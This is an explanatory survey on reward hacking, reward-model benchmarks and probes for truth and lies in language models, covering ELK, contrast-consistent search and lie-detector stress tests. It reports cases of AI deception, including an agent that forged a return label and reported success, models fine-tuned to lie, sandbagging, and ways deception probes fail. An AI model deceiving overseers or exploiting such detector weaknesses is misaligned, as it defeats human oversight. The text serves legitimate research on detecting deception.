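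Whether developers should give partial credit can depend on how much the constraints differ in difficulty. Shang and colleagues trained a language model to satisfy two constraints at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start of training, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while giving a point only for satisfying both could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, both schemes usually worked.

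### What benchmark scores predict

Benchmarks for reward models consist mostly of comparisons whose correct answers are known. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had reward models pick the one correct response out of four for 1,865 prompts on topics such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. They then used 113 reward models to select the best of 16 responses on seven other tests. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their results on those tests.

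A reward model's benchmark score predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. In training runs with 17 reward models, very low scores indicated poor results, but reward models that suited the training setup did about equally well whether they scored 49.8 or 68.5. If the reward model and the language model had been built from different base models, training often brought no improvement, even with a top-scoring reward model. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model within their own setup rather than use the reward model itself.

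Other evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models with similar scores on several benchmarks. Reward rose steadily during training with both, but one of the resulting language models kept improving on tests of general ability, coding and other skills, while the other's performance collapsed. In Shang and colleagues' experiments with 13 reward models and four language models, the correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They predicted the gain somewhat better by ignoring ranking errors among responses that score below the language model's average, since training moves the model away from those responses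 anyway.

By contrast, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores track the results of both best-of-$n$ selection and reinforcement learning much more closely than other benchmarks' scores do. *RoboReward* (2026) found a strong positive correlation between accuracy and reinforcement-learning results in simulated robot tasks. It measured accuracy by the average error in the predicted reward. Unlike ranking accuracy, this measure penalizes scores that are too close together, which may explain part of the difference.

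Selecting the best of 16 responses is a mild use of a reward model. It has a divergence of only 1.8 from the language model and can only return responses that the language model wrote by itself, so a benchmark of ordinary responses can reasonably test a reward model for this use. Reinforcement learning, however, goes on to produce responses that no fixed benchmark contains.

### Proxies that can never be hacked

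Reward hacking happens when optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor results under the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked what it would take to rule this out completely. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the values of a policy under the true reward and the proxy. The pair is hackable if some policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ satisfy

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

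If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 in true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair of proxy and true reward is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot only chooses which rooms to clean, because no set of rooms scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward than another set.

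The pair becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A policy that always cleans just the attic is worth 1 under both rewards. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten is worth 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the first policy higher, but the true reward ranks the second higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every random policy is allowed, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same value. This remains true if the robot considers only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. For a finite list of policies, however, some useful unhackable proxy always exists.

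The result is less alarming than it may seem because the definition counts any reversal between two policies, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to find them. It also counts policies with a low proxy value and a high true value, which are usually harmless. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and note that a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice.

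*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a weaker definition by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues. It considers proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and calls such a proxy hackable only if the policy $\pi^*$ that maximizes it satisfies

$$J_1(\pi^*) < J_1(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Suppose the reference robot cleans each room half the time, for an average true reward of 1.5. A robot that maximizes the two-room proxy earns at least 2, so this proxy is acceptable. A robot that maximizes the attic-only proxy and does no unrewarded work earns 1, so that proxy is hackable. This definition is closer to what a developer needs to know, but beating the reference policy is a much lower standard than coming close to the best policy.

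### Limits, pessimism and fresh comparisons

Developers often subtract a penalty for divergence from the reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r(x,y)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The policy that maximizes this multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. With $\lambda = 1$, a score 3 points higher makes a response about 20 times more likely relative to the others. This restrains small errors well but large ones poorly. If the reward model mistakenly scores a one-in-a-million response 15 points above all the rest, its probability rises to 77 percent. A larger $\lambda$ would prevent this but would also limit real improvements.

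In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. At any divergence, the gold reward was no higher with the penalty than without it, though they warn this result may depend on their training settings. They also point out that a very small, targeted change in a policy can alter its behavior substantially. Raising the probability of a harmful response from one in a million to one in a hundred adds a divergence of only about 0.08, which is less than choosing the better of two responses adds.

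Another remedy is to lower the score of a response when the data leave its quality uncertain. A developer can train several reward models on the same comparisons and use the lowest score. Suppose three models score an ordinary answer at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and a strange one at −1, 1 and 6. Both answers average 2, but their lowest scores are 1.9 and −1, so the language model learns to give the ordinary answer. This approximates choosing a policy that does well under every reward in the identified set, using a few fitted models in place of the whole set.

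Aouad and colleagues cite a proof that a pessimistic estimate can succeed where the ordinary one fails, provided the comparisons cover the relevant responses well enough. They also cite a 2023 study in which Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that using groups of reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. If all the models in a group have learned to reward length, their scores will be wrong in the same way.

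Fresh comparisons can correct an error that all the reward models share. The developer trains for a while, asks people to compare the new responses, refits the reward model and continues. This supplies data where optimization has taken the policy, which is where the old reward model was least reliable. If a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, the reinforcement-learning formula gives

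$$R = k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d \log k.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $d = 5$, one round is past the peak and yields 0.98, while four rounds yield 4.44. Gao and colleagues caution that this calculation assumes the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in every round and must break down when the rounds become very short. New comparisons also failed to correct the robots trained on misleading rewards.

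New comparisons can't correct the annotators' mistakes. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. People who judge the same misleading view again will give the same wrong answer, and the refitted reward model will accurately predict that answer.

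## Whether a probe reads the intended concept

People can't correctly label answers that fool them, but the language model that wrote them may still contain accurate information about the questions. Researchers look for that information with a probe, a simple predictor that takes the model's activations as input and outputs a property such as a word's part of speech or a sentence's truth. Probing research flourished between 2016 and 2019. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), it produced a rich catalogue of the information present in activations.

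### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants a probe for truth. The researcher collects statements with known answers, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country", runs each one through the language model and records the activations at one layer, often at the last word. Call this list of numbers $h$. A linear probe turns it into a probability,

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

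with the same $\sigma$ as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The language model itself does not change.

The researcher then tests the probe on new statements. Accuracy depends on where the researcher puts the cutoff between "true" and "false", so many studies report the AUROC instead. The AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. It is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for guessing, and 0 for a probe that ranks everything backward.

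A high score shows that the label is readable from the activations. It doesn't show that the probe reads truth. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers, $t$, which is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $c$, which is 1 for statements that most people believe and −1 for the rest. If most people are right about every training statement, $t$ and $c$ are always equal, and the probe's score (with $b = 0$) is

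$$w_t t + w_c c = (w_t + w_c)\,t.$$

The weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) therefore make identical predictions, and more statements of the same kind can't distinguish them. But for a true statement that most people reject, they give scores of 2, −2 and 0.

Training usually includes a penalty on large weights, which favors (1, 1) among these. But if the model represents common belief twice as strongly, so that $c$ is 2 or −2, the penalty favors (0.4, 0.8) among weights that fit equally well. It favors putting more weight on the more strongly represented feature, whether or not that feature is truth. The probe then gives the unpopular truth a score of −1.2 and calls it false.

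### Memorized labels

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. A probe with enough capacity might recognize each word and recall its usual label. To measure this, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels and kept that label wherever the word appeared. These labels contain no grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing. They call accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task "selectivity".

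| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate, but the large network could have done nearly as well with meaningless labels, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

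*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this one because the task looks nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but it always has the same label in the control task. Later controls often target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will work when a researcher transplants them. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat it, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another.

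Controls like these can't show whether a probe reads truth or common belief. A probe that reads common belief would easily beat random labels, because the model represents common belief.

### Two reporters

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu illustrated this problem with a thought experiment in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). An AI system protects a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the cameras will show after each possible action, and people choose the action whose predicted video looks best. A thief might take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The video would still look fine, but the system may represent the theft internally. The developers therefore train a reporter, a second program that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?"

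One possible reporter translates what the system represents about the diamond. Another predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and outputs that.

| Situation | Human label | Translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe and visible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond gone, empty stand visible | No | No | No |
| Diamond gone, photograph in front of the camera | Yes | No | Yes |

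Let $K(x)$ be what the system knows about situation $x$ and $H(x)$ what a person would conclude. The translator reports $K(x)$ and the simulator reports $H(x)$, but the labels are always $H(x)$. If people label only the situations they understand, $K(x) = H(x)$ in every example, and both reporters fit the data equally well however many labels there are. If the data include some situations in which people were fooled, the simulator fits better. With 1,000 wrong labels among 100,000, the translator matches 99 percent of the labels and the simulator matches all of them. Adding more labels of the same kind then favors the simulator, which is the wrong reporter.

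Opening the vault would give the right label in the last row. But people can't check everything that a more capable system understands, and the two reporters can still differ on what people can't check. Preferring the simpler reporter helps only if translating the system's knowledge is simpler than simulating a person, which nobody can confirm from the labels.

A linear probe is too simple to simulate a person, but it doesn't need to if the language model already represents what people believe. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, think this is likely, because the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people are useful for predicting text on the internet. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, list other properties that could match the labels, such as "true and easily verified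 online" and "true and socially acceptable to assert". Researchers can choose statements that rule out some of these properties, but not all, because they can only label statements whose truth they can establish.

### Truth without labels

If human labels cause the trouble, one option is to look for truth without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed one such method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and the researchers expected few other features to have this kind of consistency.

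For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the method runs two texts through the language model, $x^+$ with the answer "Yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "No". It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't just read the last word. It then trains a probe to minimize the average over all questions of

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

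The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet this condition, so the second term penalizes low confidence. The second term is 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1.

CCS answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly on average across five language models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly gave 67.2 percent, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7 percent. Prompts full of wrong answers lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. One would expect this if the probe read something closer to the model's knowledge than to its output.

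The loss doesn't determine whether a high $p$ means true or false. Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate on the test questions, which requires labels. They also describe a way that could, in principle, decide without labels.

### Why consistency does not single out truth

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss leaves far more open than the direction of the answer. Take any yes-or-no property of questions, say whether the question mentions an animal, and let $h(q)$ be 1 if question $q$ has it and 0 otherwise. Now consider a probe with

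$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q).$$

The first term of the loss is $[h(q) - (1 - (1 - h(q)))]^2 = 0$. The second term is also zero, because either $h(q)$ or $1 - h(q)$ is always zero. So the probe reaches the lowest possible loss even though its answer to each question depends only on whether the question mentions an animal. With 20 questions there are more than a million possible patterns of answers, and all of them reach zero loss.

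Adding more laws of probability would exclude some patterns but would not isolate truth. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that for any statement $x$ and property $P$,

$$\Pr(x \text{ and } P) + \Pr(\text{not } x \text{ or not } P) = 1.$$

If $P$ is "most people believe $x$", then "true and commonly believed" is as coherent as "true".

The theorem allows any probe. A linear probe on real activations can't produce most of these patterns, so CCS might still find truth in practice. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by appending "Banana" or "Shed" at random to film reviews and using CCS to classify each review as positive or negative. Accuracy fell to chance, and many of the probes had learned to detect the random word perfectly. In another test, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and attributed a randomly chosen opinion to her. The probes predicted Alice's opinion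 rather than the review's sentiment.

In a less artificial test, the task was to identify the topic of a text. In the prompt's examples, Alice answered wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but correctly about everything else. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies, while doing fairly well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

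A standard method that finds the direction of greatest variation, without requiring consistency, made predictions similar to those of CCS. This suggests that CCS mostly finds whatever is most prominent. The experiments clearly show that the probes did not read the review, but they don't show exactly what the probes read instead. Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe that seems to read Alice's opinion might only check whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one in the answer.

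Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS can fail even without added distractions. They applied it to plain factual sentences and their negations. It reached a very low loss but was only 50 to 57 percent accurate. The minimum possible score is 50 percent, because accuracy is computed using the better of the two ways to read the probe's output. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for plain sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, although about half of each were true. The probe had learned to detect negation, despite the subtraction meant to prevent this. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that even when the subtraction works, the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge.

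Labels did not prevent such failures. Levinstein and Herrmann also trained ordinary probes on true and false statements about several subjects. The probes were 81 to 83 percent accurate on scientific facts, a subject they weren't trained on, but only 37 to 41 percent accurate on negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe that ignored the word "doesn't" would score about 18 percent on the negated facts. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53 and 60 percent.

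### Probes for lies

Much recent work tries to detect when a language model makes false statements while representing the truth. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on facts, each preceded by an instruction to be honest or dishonest. They reported that it caught at least 96 percent of deceptive responses, with false alarms on 1 percent of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work, found an error in the code that set the cutoff, and measured a detection rate of 73.2 percent after correcting it.

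Cooney and colleagues also tested detectors on models that researchers had fine-tuned to lie. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green may not be lying, because it may have learned to represent the sky as green or to repeat the sentence by reflex. They therefore built 13 models that state the truth in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. One reasons that the user is female, picks the feminine form in a French translation, and then tells the user that it has no information about their gender.

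When the prompt asked models to lie, two probes and a detector based on output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5. On the fine-tuned models, the scores of all three fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning did better, at 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie.

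von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for what such probes read instead. They had language models play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. When true answers came from the assistant and false ones from the character, a probe could succeed by recognizing the character's prompt. They therefore also placed both answers after that prompt. A further test set truth against obedience. The prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to rank a correct answer in round brackets above a wrong one in square brackets. The table gives the AUROC of six probes for Llama 3.3 70B.

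| What the probe trained on | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| 129,776 honest and dishonest replies to shared prompts | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| True and false statements | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
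| The same, another topic, and questions with an order to answer falsely | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The probe with by far the most training data had the lowest score in the last column. In its data, as in most of the other probes' data, honest answers were probably also the compliant ones, so more examples of that kind couldn't teach it to distinguish honesty from compliance. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the last probe, which learned from examples in which the obedient answer was false. Its perfect score against obedience is therefore unsurprising, but its results on the characters are evidence that the change helped. Probes can still rely on other shortcuts. For the newer Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar tests, but its AUROC was only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

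### Kinds of deception absent from training

A probe can transfer perfectly between topics and still depend on a shortcut. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history, but all the lies followed the same template, which the probe may have learned to recognize. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found a similar shortcut in a detector that reads text instead of activations. The detector had learned to recognize which model wrote the text. It caught 89 percent of cases of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, when the honest and dishonest texts came from different models, but 2 percent when both came from the same model.

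Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tried a more powerful detector by fine-tuning whole language models to judge whether an answer was a lie. They trained on half of their lie types. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the rest, barely better than asking a model that had not been fine-tuned. Combining more datasets did not help. The labels were also uncertain, since a check by another language model changed about a quarter of them.

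There may be no single deception signal for a probe to find. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 deception probes. Choosing the best one for all purposes raised the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best one for each type of deception, in hindsight, raised it by 0.108. Choosing by type can help an organization that knows which type of deception it is worried about, but not an auditor looking for an unknown hidden tendency. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) demonstrates that a model can also mislead people without stating anything false, in which case even a perfect truth probe has no lie to detect.

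### Screening and certification

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested probes on the reports of AI agents that carry out everyday tasks such as returning a purchase. One agent couldn't forward a return label, so it wrote a fake one, sent it, and reported success. A language model labeled the reports by comparing them with records of what the agents had done. A probe for outright false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 percent of the false claims when the cutoff was set to allow false alarms on 2 percent of honest runs, and 18.9 percent when the cutoff was set to allow them on 1 percent.

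Suppose 100 of 10,000 reports contain a false claim. At the 2 percent setting, the probe flags 57 of them along with 198 honest reports. Although more than three quarters of the flags are false alarms, a reviewer who reads all 255 flagged reports finds 57 with false claims, compared with two or three in 255 reports picked at random.

When a probe is used to choose reports for review, it doesn't matter much what the probe reads. Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through a separate model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations, so the probe had no access to the internal state of the agent that wrote the report. It must have relied on signs of deception that GLM-4.7-Flash detected in the transcript. Those signs are enough to choose reports for review, as long as future deception leaves similar ones.

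The absence of a flag is much weaker evidence. In the example, a report that passes has a 0.44 percent chance of containing a false claim, compared with 1 percent before the test. Passing doesn't lower the chance at all if a new kind of deception triggers the probe no more often than honesty does, which nearly happened with some detectors on the fine-tuned liars.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors will be one useful auditing tool among many, from a "strong hope", that they will support claims such as a 95 percent probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one well out of reach. Testing whether a detector fulfills the strong hope requires models whose beliefs researchers already know. Researchers at Google DeepMind argue that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label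 as deceptive or honest. Cooney and colleagues argue that this requirement is circular, because showing that a model believes something other than what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test a detector only on lies that another method can already expose.

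## Whether a model uses what a probe reads

Even if a probe reads the intended concept, the model may not use that information to produce its answers. A network can compute something and carry it forward without any later layer depending on it.

### Two copies of one variable

Suppose one layer of a model holds two copies of a variable $x$, which is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Later layers compute the output $y$ from the first copy only:

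$$a_1 = x, \qquad a_2 = x, \qquad y = a_1.$$

The model answers "true" when $y$ is positive. A probe on $a_2$ perfectly predicts both the label and the model's answer on every new statement the researcher tries. But if the researcher runs a true statement through the model and changes $a_2$ from 1 to −1, the probe's reading switches to "false" while the model still answers "true". Changing $a_1$ instead switches the model's answer but not the probe's reading.

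Ordinary statements can't show which copy matters, because the two copies always match on them. The researcher found out by making the copies differ, much as the demand curve could be identified because rainfall shifted supply but not demand.

### Ablation, steering and swapping

Researchers usually make such changes along a direction $v$ of length one in the activations $h$. Ablation removes whatever the activations contain along that direction:

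$$h \leftarrow h - (v \cdot h)\,v.$$

Steering adds a fixed amount $\alpha$ of the direction:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

Swapping replaces the component along $v$ with its value from another input, the source:

$$h \leftarrow h + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h)\,v.$$

For a true statement in the example, ablating $a_1$ makes the output 0, steering it by −2 makes the output −1, and swapping in its value from a false statement also makes the output −1. The same edits to $a_2$ don't change the output. Swapping is a demanding test because the output should become the specific one implied by the source statement.

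Removing part of a model's activations can also do general damage, so these experiments need controls. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on both images and text. They found the direction that separates image activations from text activations and removed it while the models solved problems written in words. The accuracy of one model, Chameleon-7B, fell by 27.6 points on a navigation task and rose by 5.6 on a logic task. As a control, they removed other directions that made up equally large parts of the activations, and this did not hurt performance on the navigation task more than on the logic task.

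Two of their models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro, resemble the two-copy example. Each has one pathway for interpreting images and another for generating them. Probes could read spatial information from the interpreting pathway, but removing the corresponding direction there caused broad damage. Removal in the generating pathway mainly hurt spatial reasoning.

An ablation that changes nothing can also be misleading. Suppose a model stores two copies of $x$, which is either 0 or 1, and later layers take the larger copy. When $x$ is 1, setting either copy to zero leaves the output at 1, although the model uses both. The researcher has to set both to zero at once to see the effect.

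### The parts of a truth probe

A model can use a probe's direction even if it doesn't use much of what the probe weights heavily. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions wrongly and broke down an existing truth probe for the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list (here, 16,384).

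They ranked the features in two ways: by how closely each one aligned with the probe, and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one. They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how many answers changed. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13 percent of answers, compared with 6 percent for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1 percent for random features. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading by 24 percent, compared with 5 percent for the shared features. On statements not used in the ranking, the gap in changed answers was narrower, at 12.2 percent for the shared features and 8.5 percent for the probe-only ones.

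The probe's direction did contain what the model uses, since removing the whole direction changed 18.1 percent of answers. Ranking features by alignment was misleading because it left out how active each feature was. A perfectly aligned feature with an activation of 0.01 contributes 0.01 to the probe's reading, while a feature with an alignment of 0.2 and an activation of 1 contributes 0.2. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by their contributions, removing them changed 17.6 percent of answers.

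Removing the shared features did not make the model more honest. In a run with 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent. The intervention shows that these features push the model toward saying "True", but not that they represent truth. The experiment covers only one layer of one model.

### Why the best-fitting probe can be inert

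The way researchers fit a probe affects whether it finds a direction that the model uses. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, compared ordinary least squares, which only minimizes prediction error, with ridge regression, which also penalizes large weights. Describe the activations by directions along which they vary without correlation, and let $z$ be the activation along one of these. With $n$ examples, a target $f$ and a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the probe's weight on that direction is

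$$w = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(z,f)}{\operatorname{Var}(z) + \lambda/n}.$$

Ordinary least squares is the case $\lambda = 0$. It divides by the variance alone, so it can give a large weight to a direction that hardly varies.

Suppose there are 10,000 examples and the target has a variance of 1. A direction that the model uses has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the target, so its weight is 0.5. Another direction is unrelated to the target and has a variance of 0.0001. By chance, its covariance with the target in the sample will typically be about 0.0001, which gives it a weight of 1, twice that of the useful direction. If $\lambda/n$ is 0.01, the penalty reduces the useful direction's weight only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.495, but reduces the other's from 1 to about 0.01.

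Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts of the form "(name) was born in 19". They fitted probes for the person's birth year, then swapped the component of the activations along each probe's direction between people born in different decades. If the model uses that direction, its predicted decade should change to that of the person the component came from. For comparison, they used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to make such swaps work, without regard to prediction error.

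| Direction | Error in predicting birth year | Error in decade after a swap | Variance along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

The unpenalized probe predicted birth years best, but swapping along its direction had no effect on the error, which stayed at 13.7. Swapping along the ridge probe's direction roughly halved that error. The ridge probe's direction was 26 degrees from the one found by distributed alignment search, while the unpenalized probe's was 85 degrees away.

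On Llama, the unpenalized probe's prediction error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 when it was tested on new data. Testing on new data did not reveal the problem in a small transformer trained to predict symbols from a process with three hidden states. There, the unpenalized probe predicted the probabilities of the hidden states about ten times better than the ridge probe did, even on held-out data. Steering along it had virtually no effect, however, so a researcher who judged the probes by held-out accuracy would have chosen the one that didn't work for steering.

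A penalty does not guarantee that the probe finds a direction the model uses. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by checking which probe gave the best results under intervention, since too strong a penalty also made those results worse. They chose and tested the probe on the same data. A penalty could also suppress the right direction if the activations hardly vary along it.

Steering along a ridge probe's direction can also change a model's output without showing which of several correlated features the model uses. As the penalty grows, the probe's direction approaches the direction in which activations shift when the target changes, including shifts from anything that usually changes with the target. In the two-copy example, a probe fits whenever its weights on the two copies add up to one, and the penalty favors weights of ½ and ½. Steering along that direction moves both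 copies and changes the output, even though the model ignores one of them. Likewise, if truth and common belief are correlated in the data, steering can move both and change the answer whichever one the model uses.

### How well detection predicts control

Even a high score may not be evidence of use. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked language models trivia questions and objected to their correct answers. For each model, they took the average difference between its activations when it was about to switch to a wrong answer and when it was about to stand firm as its capitulation direction. Before collecting data, they set an AUROC of 0.70 as the standard for a usable direction. They then removed the directions of three models and measured how often correct answers flipped on other questions.

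| Model | AUROC | Change in flip rate, in percentage points | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Only ablating the direction with the highest score had a detectable effect, cutting flips from 17.8 to 13.0 percent. The weakest direction also predicted flips better than directions fitted to shuffled labels, so a statistically significant probe result did not guarantee that ablation would have a detectable effect. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the quality of a probe predicts whether its direction matters, but three models are thin support for this. The interval for the smallest model includes a reduction of 4.8 points, so ablating its direction may have had the same effect as ablating the best one. A fourth model passed with a score of 0.720, but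 they did not run the ablation on it.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, gives little support to a general rule. It tested methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma models. It measured how well each method detected whether a text contained a concept and, separately, how well it made the model include the concept in its responses. Another language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

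| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature with the best detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature with a matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

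The first three methods were almost equally good at detection, but the best of them steered more than five times as well as the worst. Choosing sparse-autoencoder features by their detection scores greatly improved detection and slightly worsened steering. Under a strong penalty, ridge regression approaches the same direction as the difference between averages. The advantage of the difference between averages over the probe therefore fits Emneby and colleagues' account, though their theory does not cover the kind of probe used here.

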